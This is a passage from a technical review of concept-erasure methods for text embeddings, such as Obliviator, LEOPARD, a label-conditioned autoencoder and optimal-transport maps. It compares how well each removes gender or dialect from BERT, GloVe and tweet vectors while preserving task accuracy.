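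However, they don't measure disentanglement separately from the trade-off it is meant to explain. They also lowered the eigenvalue threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for Llama and DeepSeek, so more functions pass at each step. Some of the improvement may come from this change or from longer vectors.

The inference has a further weakness, because Obliviator's curve gives only a lower bound on how much profession accuracy an eraser can keep. A steep loss on BERT could be due to either BERT or Obliviator. Simai and colleagues ran a different eraser on the same vectors, which can separate these explanations. They applied the same probes to both methods and reported the best of five training runs for each. The table shows profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy, with Obliviator's results given as a range over its unsupervised and supervised versions.

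| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Obliviator | Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Simai and colleagues' eraser, which uses no task labels, keeps 18 points more on BERT than unsupervised Obliviator and 13 points more than the supervised version. That much of Obliviator's loss can't be due to dependencies BERT has learned, because both methods start from the same vectors. Simai and colleagues attribute the difference to Obliviator's use of HSIC to measure preserved content.

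The choice of encoder also matters less for the newer method. Moving from BERT to DeepSeek raises supervised Obliviator from 61% to 70%, but the newer method only from 74% to 76%. The Llama row is harder to compare because more gender information remains, at 63%. Unsupervised Obliviator appears to do worse on DeepSeek (50%) than on BERT (56%) at this stage of erasure, which conflicts with the improvement Akbari and colleagues reported. These are rough figures from a rival group's runs, but the newer method's lead of 13 to 18 points on BERT is too large to come from rounding.

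At the end of their talk, Akbari and colleagues divided the trade-off between utility and leakage into three regions: one that is possible, one that requires task labels and a better encoder, and one that is impossible. The BERT result of Simai and colleagues lies well beyond Obliviator's curve for BERT, yet it needed neither task labels nor a better encoder. The boundaries between the regions therefore also depend on the eraser.

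Some loss would remain even with a perfect eraser and an ideal encoder. Most nurses in the biographies are women. If Z is independent of gender, any classifier on it must predict "nurse" equally often for men and women, so it must get some biographies wrong. Simai and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with three hidden quantities, one of which they made increasingly dependent on the concept. Their eraser kept prediction of the concept at chance throughout and preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly, but it necessarily lost more of the third as the dependence grew.

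Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that neural classifiers predict profession from the original BERT vectors with about 81% accuracy. If 74% is attainable at near-chance gender accuracy, only about 7 points of loss can come from what BERT has learned, the real link between gender and profession, and any remaining faults of the newer eraser combined. Akbari and colleagues' inference is right in so far as most of the loss they observed was avoidable, but on BERT, their eraser caused the larger part of that loss.

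### Limitations

Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that Obliviator solves a non-convex problem numerically, and that finding a closed-form method that guarantees optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Training only brings an estimate of HSIC close to zero, and the method does not bound how much a stronger probe could still recover.

The method also needs a label for the concept on every training text. People may disagree about how to define the concept, and definitions differ between cultures. Another model could supply missing labels, but some would be wrong. Akbari and colleagues did not test how much such errors weaken the erasure. Supervised erasure has the same problem with task labels.

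They also warn against erasing an attribute that the task legitimately needs, such as age in medicine or income in finance. Doing so may make the model less accurate or lead it to rely on spurious correlations with remaining features, such as gender or race.

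## How far can a projection match the class distributions?

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger presented at the European Conference on AI in 2025, multiplies each vector by a single matrix, whereas Obliviator passes it through a chain of neural networks. The erased representation is Z = PX, where P is an orthogonal projection of rank r. It keeps the part of X in an r-dimensional subspace and deletes everything at right angles to it. LEACE also deletes directions, but it equalises only the class means, while LEOPARD searches for a subspace in which the whole class-conditional distributions match.

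### Training the projection

An orthogonal projection of rank r has the form P = UUᵀ, where the r columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. LEOPARD learns U by gradient descent on

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + Σ_{c<c′} MMD²(Z given C = c, Z given C = c′).

The sum runs over all pairs of classes and uses the unbiased estimator of squared MMD. The penalty before the sum is zero exactly when the columns of U meet the two conditions above. Without the penalty, training could shrink a direction that reveals the concept instead of deleting it, and a probe could scale that direction back up. Saillenfest and Lemberger set γ to 100/r² or 200/r², depending on the dataset. They initialize U to keep the first r coordinates, so the penalty starts at zero.

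The loss uses the mixture of five Gaussian kernels described earlier, which makes it sensitive to both fine and coarse differences. Each batch contains 8,192 biographies, 2,048 tweets or all 10,777 training words from GloVe.

At the end of training, UUᵀ is only approximately a projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore compute its eigenvectors, keep the r with the largest eigenvalues and set those eigenvalues to 1. This gives the nearest orthogonal projection of rank r. Its squared distance from UUᵀ equals the final value of the penalty ‖UᵀU − I‖², which is Σᵢ(sᵢ² − 1)², where s₁, …, s_r are the singular values of U. The correction can undo some of the erasure, because a direction that training had shrunk to half strength returns to full strength. It does little harm if the penalty ends close to zero.

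The rank r controls how much the eraser deletes. A lower rank makes it easier to match the class distributions but leaves fewer dimensions for other information. The user trains a projection at each of several ranks and can then pick, for instance, the largest rank at which a probe's accuracy stays below a chosen threshold.

Nothing else in the objective protects useful content. If two projections of rank 150 have the same MMD, LEOPARD's objective does not favor the one that keeps more information about professions. By contrast, the earlier method in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) looks for the projection that keeps the most variance while bringing the MMD between two groups to zero. It searches only among matrices U that meet the conditions exactly, so it needs no final correction. However, the paper tests the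 method on simulated and tabular data, not on text representations.

### Why a linear signal can survive

The cascaded version of LEOPARD first applies a linear eraser, an orthogonal form of LEACE. For a concept with K classes, this deletes the K − 1 dimensions along which the class means differ (one dimension for gender in the biographies). LEOPARD then learns a projection within the remaining d − K + 1 dimensions. The class means stay equal, since a linear map sends equal means to equal means. The two stages together still form one orthogonal projection of rank r.

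Deleting this one direction first makes a large difference on BERT vectors of biographies. Each cell gives a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender, then accuracy on profession. Chance is 53.5% for gender and about 30% for profession.

| Rank (of 768) | Standard | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 97.0% / 79.5% | 93.7% / 78.5% |
| 500 | 93.4% / 78.9% | 79.7% / 75.5% |
| 250 | 88.2% / 77.4% | 59.7% / 70.1% |
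| 150 | 82.1% / 75.5% | 55.9% / 65.5% |
| 50 | 69.0% / 67.9% | 54.1% / 54.1% |

Cascaded training erases more than standard training at every rank, and it also gives a better trade-off between removing gender and preserving profession. The cascaded projection of rank 350 leaves 67.4% accuracy on gender and 72.7% on profession, so its gender accuracy is lower and its profession accuracy higher than those of the standard projection of rank 50.

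Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that matching distributions through MMD does not explicitly align the class means. Under a Gaussian kernel, a squared MMD of zero would guarantee equal means, because it implies identical distributions. But training at a fixed rank generally doesn't reach zero. It stops at the smallest value that gradient descent finds among projections of that rank, and a strong linear signal can remain even when that value is small.

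Suppose a representation has 200 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 within both classes, and the class means differ by 4 in one coordinate. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is right 97.7% of the time. The bandwidth heuristic gives a σ of about 20, and squared MMD under a single Gaussian kernel is then only 0.024. If the representation had only the coordinate that differs, the heuristic would give a smaller σ and squared MMD would be 0.89. The classifier can give the other 199 coordinates zero weight, but the kernel depends on distances between whole vectors, which come mostly from those coordinates. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), the closely related median heuristic makes the bandwidth grow roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

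The effect is stronger for differences in variance. If one coordinate follows N(0, 1) in class A and N(0, 4) in class B, adding 199 neutral coordinates lowers squared MMD from 0.051 to about 0.00002, although a classifier can still be right 66% of the time. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) derives that, for a variance difference in a single coordinate, the ratio of squared MMD to the Kullback-Leibler divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the number of dimensions. Neutral coordinates do not affect the divergence. The dilution is probably milder for BERT vectors because their coordinates are correlated.

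Experiments with batch size suggest that standard training also stops before it finds the best projection. At rank 200, reducing the batch size from 8,192 biographies to 2,048 slightly improved erasure, lowering accuracy on gender from 85.7% to 83.5%. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of MMD, but they allow four times as many updates in the same number of passes through the data. After the linear stage, smaller batches weakened erasure instead. Cascaded training at rank 200 left accuracy on gender at 57.3% with batches of 8,192 and 65.3% with batches of 512, presumably because the remaining differences are weak and need precise estimates.

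Mixing kernels also makes a considerable difference on biographies, although Saillenfest and Lemberger describe results with one kernel as comparable. With a single kernel, they had to reduce the rank to 50 to bring gender accuracy down to 58.1%, which left profession accuracy at 57.8%. Five kernels at rank 200 left slightly less gender information and kept profession accuracy at 68.1%.

The cascade does not help every nonlinear eraser. FaRM and KRaM already remove linear signals well in practice, and applying LEACE first barely changed their results on biographies. On tweets, adding LEACE lowered sentiment accuracy from 73.9% to 66.9% for FaRM and 65.8% for KRaM. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) extends the idea with an eraser that repeatedly moves vectors against the gradient of a nonlinear probe. Its best version first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which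 the class variances differ most, which removes the simplest differences before the iterative steps.

### Word vectors and neighbourhood overlap

On GloVe, the comparison rests on word similarity and on neighbourhood overlap, the measure that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues introduced with KRaM. If N_k(x) is the set of the k vectors nearest to x before erasure and N_k(z) the corresponding set after erasure, then

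A_k = average of |N_k(x) ∩ N_k(z)| / k.

A value of 1 means every word keeps all k neighbours, while random vectors give an average of k/n for n words. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set k to half the dataset size because the overlap then best tracked classification accuracy in a simulation where they gradually deleted information.

In the next table, binary gender has two classes, male-biased and female-biased words, and the three-class version adds neutral words. Word similarity is the rank correlation with human ratings on 196 word pairs.

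| GloVe vectors | Binary gender | Three classes | Overlap | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 0.50 | – |
| Original | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 81.1% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 36.4% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 36.1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, standard, rank 75 | 57.3% | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, rank 125 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

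Cascaded LEOPARD erases gender about as completely as FaRM and KRaM and preserves more of the geometry. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the projection, which they say preserves the distances between vectors. But the projection preserves a distance only if the difference between the two vectors lies within the subspace it keeps, and it shortens all others. Deleting 175 of the 300 dimensions changes many distances and leaves the overlap only about halfway between random and intact.

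Overlap over half the vocabulary is also a coarse measure, because a word can lose nearly all its close neighbours and still have an overlap well above 0.5. Saillenfest later counted only the nearest 1% of words and found that FaRM kept 13% of these neighbours and KRaM kept 10%, when 1% would be expected by chance.

### Biographies

On biographies, gender could still be predicted with 55.9% accuracy and profession with 65.5% after the rank-150 cascaded projection. In the same tests, the accuracies were 56.4% and 51.4% for KRaM, and 58.8% and 55.6% for FaRM. The linear projection kept 14 points more profession accuracy than KRaM's neural network, with nearly equal gender leakage. The eraser of Simai and colleagues has since kept more profession accuracy, about 74%.

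Minimum description length, where higher is supposed to be better, ranks the erasers differently, with 237 kilobits for FaRM, 212 for KRaM and 192 for LEOPARD at rank 150. Saillenfest and Lemberger computed these values on 100,000 biographies, and sending that many gender labels directly would take about 100 kilobits. All three values are about twice that or more, so they probably reflect how badly the probe overfitted and are a poor measure of how much gender information remained.

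The fairness results come from profession classifiers trained on the erased vectors. The last column is the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Biographies | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Parity difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
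| Cascaded, rank 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Cascaded, rank 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Cascaded, rank 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Standard, rank 10 | 53.4% | 0.066 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

At rank 250, the errors no longer closely follow the gender balance of the professions, but accuracy drops by about 9 points. To reduce the TPR gap and parity difference to about KRaM's level, LEOPARD has to lose nearly as much accuracy as KRaM does.

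The parity differences also show that none of these representations is independent of gender. At rank 50, the parity difference is 0.29, so the predicted profession alone would be enough to predict gender with about 57% accuracy in a balanced group. The probe scores only 0.6 points above chance at that rank, so it evidently missed some of the remaining gender information.

### When the concept does not lie in a subspace

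Saillenfest and Lemberger assume that a linear subspace contains all the information about a concept. For the projection to work well, this subspace also has to be small. The subspace isn't small on GloVe, even though the gender labels come from a single direction. Other dimensions vary with that direction, and a nonlinear probe still scores 96.3% after LEACE equalises the class means.

For some data, no useful projection removes the concept. Suppose classes A and B are both normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 in every direction for A and 4 for B. Any projection leaves the same difference in the dimensions it keeps. Even after a rank-1 projection, a probe can identify the class about 66% of the time, so only deleting everything removes the concept. A nonlinear eraser could divide each vector by its length, which removes the concept completely and keeps the vector's direction.

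Dialect in tweets may be closer to this case. The 300-dimensional vectors come from DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis and then trained further on sentiment. Chance accuracy is 50% for both labels.

| DIAL | Dialect accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.150 | 0.258 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.066 | 0.039 |
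| Cascaded, rank 75 | 73.3% | 73.5% | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| Cascaded, rank 50 | 67.6% | 71.8% | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| Cascaded, rank 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| Standard, rank 15 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 0.042 | 0.022 |

At rank 15, LEOPARD has deleted 285 of the 300 dimensions, yet it still leaves more dialect information than FaRM and KRaM and loses more sentiment accuracy. Its lower TPR gap comes with that loss of accuracy. The two neural erasers remove most of the dialect signal and preserve sentiment, so the two are separable in these vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that linear projections are inherently limited when an encoder represents a concept nonlinearly.

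Part of the remaining leakage, however, came from using only five kernels. With ten, the cascaded projection of rank 15 reduced dialect accuracy to 54.2%, close to FaRM and KRaM, but sentiment accuracy was 68.6%, about 5 points below theirs. This loss of sentiment accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against a small dialect subspace than the 57.2% dialect accuracy.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also found that KRaM erased less when restricted to a linear map. Dialect accuracy after erasure rose from 54.0% to 67.5% on DIAL, and gender accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.0% on GloVe. LEOPARD later reached 51.8% on GloVe with a linear map, so KRaM's failure there came from its objective or its training, not from linearity. The same may be partly true on DIAL.

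LEOPARD is also limited to discrete concepts, because its loss compares separate groups. One could erase several concepts at once by adding up their losses, though Saillenfest and Lemberger did not test this. For a continuous concept, such as age, they recommend FaRM or KRaM. Another option could be to replace MMD with HSIC, which needs only a kernel that compares values of the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger name nonlinear erasers trained to match the class distributions as the next step, and Saillenfest later used a nonlinear method for the same goal in MUtE.

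## Can an autoencoder drop the concept and keep the rest?

LEOPARD protects useful content only by limiting how many dimensions it deletes, and Obliviator protects it through kernel measures of dependence. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a more direct criterion, which is whether a second network can rebuild the original vector from the erased one. Their eraser is a neural network e, the encoder, which turns X into Z = e(X). A decoder d takes Z together with the concept label and outputs an estimate of X. The two networks train together to minimise

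E‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, C).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on dependence. Each network has two layers. For BERT, the encoder turns 768 numbers into 512. The decoder represents the label by 64 learned numbers and appends them to Z. Training takes 500 passes through the data and uses no task labels. After training, the encoder erases the concept without the decoder, so a new biography needs no gender label.

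### Why the decoder receives the label

Suppose a biography's vector is (u, u + 3s), where s is +1 for women and −1 for men and u is independent of gender. An encoder that outputs only u removes gender completely. If the decoder receives only u, its best prediction for the second coordinate is u, which gives a squared error of 9 for every text. To lower this error, the encoder's output Z would have to reveal s, which would raise the HSIC penalty. If the decoder also receives s, it can rebuild the vector exactly, and the two terms of the loss no longer conflict as they do in Obliviator.

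With the label supplied, the encoder doesn't need to store gender, but nothing stops it from doing so. An encoder that copies the whole vector also allows perfect reconstruction. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) tested whether the label is enough by itself. They trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the concept, and limited each code to 20 numbers. Like the variational fair autoencoder, theirs penalised codes that strayed from a standard normal distribution. The codes still depended on the digit, so they added an adversary. The loss of Simai and colleagues doesn't penalise codes for straying from a normal distribution, and it relies entirely on the HSIC term to remove gender.

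The design comes from Shaham, Katz and colleagues' *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021), which aims to recover one hidden source from a mixture when the other source is known. In one of their cases, a recording from a pregnant woman's abdomen mixes her heartbeat with the fetus's, while a recording from her chest captures only hers. They gave the known source to the decoder and trained the encoder against an adversary that tried to predict that source. They also named HSIC as a possible replacement for the adversary. Simai and colleagues make that replacement, with gender as the known source, and describe their contribution as an analysis of erasure, not a new way to enforce independence.

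### How much an independent representation can keep

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X, and H(X | C) is the number still needed once C is known. The mutual information I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) is the number of bits that Z provides about X. Simai and colleagues want the Z with the largest I(X; Z) among all those independent of C.

The encoder is deterministic, so Z has no uncertainty left once X is known, and adding C to X cannot tell us anything more about Z. Therefore

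I(X; Z) = I(X, C; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C).

The second equality is the chain rule for mutual information. If Z is independent of C, then I(C; Z) = 0. Writing out the remaining term gives

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The encoder can't change H(X | C), which is a property of the data, so it keeps the most information by minimising H(X | Z, C), the uncertainty about the original vector X given the erased vector Z and the label C. The decoder receives both Z and C. If it rebuilds X perfectly, this uncertainty is zero and I(X; Z) reaches its maximum, H(X | C).

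Suppose the concept C is gender, with two equally common values, and the data also has four equally common professions that are independent of gender. If each of the eight combinations has its own vector X, then H(X) is 3 bits and H(X | C) is 2 bits. An eraser that outputs the profession keeps 2 bits, the most any eraser can keep if it removes gender completely. An eraser that merges the professions into two pairs keeps 1 bit, and a constant map keeps none.

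*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already proved the same upper bound. It also points out that mutual information is difficult to estimate from a finite sample, which makes it a poor training objective. The autoencoder's practical advantage is that reconstruction error is easy to compute.

A more general form of the identity is older still. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived

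I(Z; C) = I(Z; X) − H(X | C) + H(X | Z, C)

without assuming independence. When reconstruction is perfect, the last term vanishes, and every bit that Z holds beyond H(X | C) is a bit about the concept. Moyer and colleagues therefore penalised both I(Z; X) and the reconstruction error, with no adversary and no kernel. On census records, a probe recovered gender from their codes with 77.6% accuracy, where chance was 67.5%. It scored 88.2% on codes from the MMD-penalised autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, at the same task accuracy. Compression removed much of the concept but did not come close to independence.

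### The theorem and what it assumes

To say what the ceiling consists of, Simai and colleagues assume that X = f(U, C), where U is all the content other than the concept. They assume that the variables are discrete, that f is injective (no two combinations of content and concept produce the same vector) and that U is independent of C. Under these assumptions, if the decoder rebuilds X exactly and Z is independent of C, then

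I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U),

and no other deterministic representation that is independent of C keeps more information about X.

The first equality is the identity above with H(X | Z, C) = 0. The second holds because, for any fixed value of C, the map from U to X is one-to-one, so X is as uncertain as U. Knowing C doesn't reduce the uncertainty about U, because the two are independent.

Simai and colleagues present this result as guaranteeing "perfect nonlinear guardedness", which they define as independence from C together with maximal information about X. But independence is one of the premises, so the theorem adds only the claim about information. The theorem also describes only ideal solutions. Simai and colleagues state that training minimises a non-convex loss on finite samples and may not reach either condition.

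The assumptions are strong for text. In the biographies, U includes the profession, which correlates with gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulation, a weak dependence between U and C caused only a small loss.

Injectivity and independence together also imply that the class-conditional distributions have the same list of probabilities, differing only in how the vectors are labelled. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* links the ceiling on retained information to this condition. Suppose women's biographies produce two equally likely vectors and men's produce three. A deterministic eraser can only keep a group's vectors separate or merge them, so women's codes can have probabilities (½, ½) or (1), and men's can have (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅔) or (1). The two groups can share a distribution only if every biography gets the same code, which discards all the information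 even though H(X | C) is about 1.3 bits.

Real-valued vectors are less rigid, but the entropy argument doesn't directly apply to them. A deterministic code that varies continuously generally has infinite mutual information with X, so mutual information can't rank one eraser above another. Simai and colleagues instead give a bound based on distance. Suppose some function recovers U from X and C, and magnifies any error in X by at most a factor of L. If the mean squared reconstruction error is ε, the same function applied to the reconstruction recovers U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. Nobody knows L for BERT, so the bound gives no number for the biographies. It does show that a low reconstruction error is good evidence of preserved content only if that content noticeably affects the vector.

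A code can also keep as much information about X as possible and still be useless for a task. Suppose half of women and half of men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. The encoder outputs 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and 0 for everyone else. This code is independent of gender. With the gender label, the decoder can work out the profession and rebuild X, so the code reaches the ceiling of 1 bit. But a classifier that sees only the code can't predict profession better than chance. The theorem guarantees that someone with both Z and C can recover U, but erasure is usually meant to let people use Z without C.

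If 60% of people were nurses, this code would equal 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men, and the HSIC penalty would detect the difference. Simai and colleagues add an assumption that rules out such swaps, but they need it only for their result on changing the concept. The assumption can't hold for content that varies continuously. If u follows N(0, 1), an encoder could output u for women and −u for men, and the output would still be independent of gender. The loss doesn't prevent this. Neural networks probably avoid it because they tend to map similar vectors to similar codes, and the measured task accuracy shows that Z remains useful without the label.

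### Why HSIC does not measure preserved information

Obliviator preserves content by maximising HSIC between Z and the original vectors. Simai and colleagues object that a larger HSIC need not mean more information. With a fixed bandwidth, shrinking the codes lowers HSIC but leaves mutual information unchanged. Shrinking can therefore give two pairs of variables with different mutual information the same HSIC, so neither measure can be computed from the other alone.

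This proof relies on rescaling, which Akbari and colleagues prevent by giving every code length 1. However, HSIC can still reward a loss of information. Suppose X takes four equally likely values in two close pairs, with a kernel similarity of 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 between pairs. The average similarity, including each vector's similarity to itself, is 0.525. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves 0.375 within a pair and −0.425 between pairs. HSIC multiplies these values by the similarities between the codes and averages over all combinations, so it is largest when the codes within a pair are identical and the codes of different pairs are as far apart as possible.

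With codes of length 1 and a bandwidth of 1, the maximum HSIC is 0.184. The eraser reaches it by mapping each pair to a single point and placing the two points at opposite ends of the sphere. This code keeps 1 of the 2 bits. A code that spaces all four vectors evenly over the sphere keeps both bits, but its HSIC is only 0.087.

An encoder can't lower reconstruction error by merging two different vectors, so training favors a merge only if it lowers the penalty on the concept. In that case, the autoencoder may also discard small differences between vectors, because losing them adds little to the reconstruction error.

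Simai and colleagues concede that a stricter normalisation can fix the problem with HSIC under additional conditions. It would require the codes to vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between coordinates. In the example, this would exclude the merged code, which varies along only one line. Obliviator's normalisation doesn't include this requirement.

The objection applies only to maximising HSIC. With suitable kernels, HSIC and mutual information are both zero exactly when the variables are independent, so the autoencoder can still use HSIC as its penalty on the concept.

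### Results on biographies

At a similar level of erasure on BERT vectors, profession accuracy is 13 to 18 points higher with the autoencoder than with Obliviator. It is also higher on the other three encoders. The next table compares the autoencoder's results with a profession classifier's accuracy on the original vectors, which Simai and colleagues report for three of the four encoders.

| Encoder | Gender after erasure | Profession after erasure | Profession before erasure |
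|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 80.5% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | – |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 84.8% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 83.4% |

After erasure, DeepSeek's vectors give higher accuracy than BERT's, but they lose more, about 8.5 points compared with 6.5. This does not fit Akbari and colleagues' suggestion that a more capable encoder loses less accuracy to erasure. The loss on Llama is small, but the probe is still about 9 points above chance at that point.

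The penalty weight λ controls the trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping other information. On BERT, values between 0.1 and 0.5 keep profession accuracy at 76% to 77% but leave more gender information. With λ = 5, gender accuracy falls to 54.7%, about a point above chance, and profession accuracy falls to 72.3%. Raising λ further erases little more. Longer training has a similar effect. After 200 passes through the data, gender accuracy is 60.4% and profession accuracy is 76.3%, so the remaining 300 passes lower gender accuracy by 5.7 points and profession accuracy by 4. Simai and colleagues use λ = 5 as the default on all three datasets.

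Each probe in the comparison with Obliviator has five hidden layers and was trained three times. For each method, Simai and colleagues report the run with the largest total of task accuracy minus concept accuracy, whereas Akbari and colleagues reported the lowest trade-off curve from their runs. The newer figures are therefore more optimistic for both methods, but this is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap on BERT.

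The cause of the gap is less clear. Simai and colleagues attribute it to using reconstruction to measure preserved content. But their method also gives the decoder the label, trains one encoder continuously and keeps 512 numbers per text, while Obliviator trains a chain of encoders and may reduce a vector to a handful of functions. They did not report a version that changes only the preservation term, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole design than for this explanation.

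### Results on tweets

On both DIAL tasks, the autoencoder clearly outperforms unsupervised Obliviator on BERT vectors. On DIAL-Mention, it matches the trade-off of supervised Obliviator, which trains on the mention labels. On DIAL-Sentiment, it keeps more accuracy than supervised Obliviator once little dialect information remains.

One of the probes, a network with four layers, gives the following accuracies on the erased vectors.

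| Task | Dialect | Chance for dialect | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 52.9% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 64.1% | 63.1% | 67.2% |

Other kinds of probe and a statistical test of independence still detect some dialect information, so the erasure is close to complete on these data but not exact.

The autoencoder also preserves more accuracy at the same level of fairness. At a demographic parity difference of about 0.03, a sentiment classifier trained on its vectors is about 69% accurate, compared with 67% for supervised Obliviator and 60% for unsupervised Obliviator. At a TPR gap of about 0.04, the autoencoder reaches roughly 70%, while unsupervised Obliviator barely reaches 60% and the supervised version never gets the gap that low.

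### Run time

Simai and colleagues estimate that the autoencoder takes about 549 seconds to make 500 passes over the BERT biographies, compared with 1,506 seconds for 15 steps of unsupervised Obliviator, both on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor. They projected these totals from the time for each pass (about 1.1 seconds) and each step (about 100 seconds). The autoencoder also uses less memory at its peak, 5.2 GB compared with 8.2 GB, because it doesn't have to store kernel features of the original vectors.

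Akbari and colleagues measured much shorter times for Obliviator, their own method. On an older processor, an RTX A6000, it reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from the BERT biographies to chance in 483 seconds without task labels and 750 seconds with them. For DeepSeek vectors, it took 425 seconds without task labels, while Simai and colleagues reported 2,499 seconds for Obliviator and 1,274 for their own method. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on the full dataset at once, while Simai and colleagues ran it in batches.

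The claim that the autoencoder is two to three times faster thus holds for one implementation of Obliviator but not for the original implementation on biographies. The autoencoder's lead is clearer on DIAL-Mention, where 500 passes take about 370 seconds, compared with the 1,542 seconds Akbari and colleagues reported for Obliviator, although different hardware accounts for part of the gap. All of these times are short enough that run time matters little when choosing between the two methods.

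### Changing the concept with the decoder

The decoder can also change a concept instead of removing it. If it receives a woman's erased vector with the label "male", it outputs a vector in the original space that resembles a man's. On BERT, a gender classifier trained on unaltered vectors classified 99.9% of these outputs as male, and a profession classifier was still right 78.2% of the time. The same approach can steer a language model as it generates text, but replacing the model's internal state at every word lets reconstruction errors build up. Simai and colleagues therefore add to the state only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels. This lowered the average toxicity score of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency.

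When Simai and colleagues decoded every BERT biography with the label "male" and trained a new profession classifier on the outputs, it scored 80.0%. Because the label was fixed, the outputs varied only with Z, so Z must contain enough information for that accuracy. Yet classifiers trained directly on Z reached only about 77%, even at the weakest penalties. Perhaps the autoencoder in the steering experiment had a weaker penalty, in which case its codes probably also revealed more about gender. Otherwise, classifiers trained on Z fail to extract everything it contains, and the gender probes may also have missed some information about gender.

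## What if every class is mapped to one common distribution?

The autoencoder learns a single map for all texts and relies on a penalty to make the class distributions similar. An eraser can instead use a separate map for each class, chosen so that every class is mapped to the same target distribution Q. If the erased vectors for women's and men's biographies both follow Q, they are independent of gender, whatever Q is.

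Statisticians used this idea to "repair" tabular data before anyone applied it to text. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) takes Q to be the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution that the classes can reach with the least total squared movement. In one dimension, its quantiles are the averages of the classes' quantiles. If balanced classes A and B follow N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), their standard deviations of 1 and 2 average to 1.5. The repair multiplies class A by 1.5 and class B by 0.75, so both follow N(0, 2.25).

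But choosing the right factor requires knowing the class of every new example. If the label is missing, a classifier has to predict it, and the best classifier for these data is right only 66% of the time. Transport therefore suits concepts that are easy to predict before erasure, such as gender from BERT vectors.

### Matching means and covariances

Whole distributions are hard to transport in hundreds of dimensions, so the simplest maps match only a few summary statistics. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) leave one class in place and move the other onto it. To match the means, they add μ_w − μ_m, the women's mean minus the men's, to every man's vector. They prove that no affine map can equalise the means while moving the vectors less. Like LEACE, this stops only linear predictors. It does nothing in the two-Gaussian example, where the means already agree.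 According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), such a shift implicitly assumes that all classes have the same covariance.

Their second map also matches the covariance matrices Σ_m and Σ_w:

z = μ_w + W(x − μ_m), where W = Σ_m^(−1/2) (Σ_m^(1/2) Σ_w Σ_m^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_m^(−1/2).

In one dimension, W is the ratio of the standard deviations. In the two-Gaussian example, moving class A onto class B doubles every value, and the distributions then match exactly. For any two normal distributions, this map is the optimal transport from one to the other.

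For other distributions, moments beyond the mean and variance can still differ. Suppose class A takes the values 1 and −1 equally often and class B follows N(0, 1). Both have mean zero and variance 1, so the map leaves both unchanged, and a probe that checks for exactly 1 or −1 identifies the class every time.

Matching the covariances stops the classes from clustering on average. The mean squared distance between two vectors depends only on the means and covariances of their classes. Once the classes share both, that distance is the same within a class as between classes. Tight local clusters could survive, but Singh and colleagues found few among biographies. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

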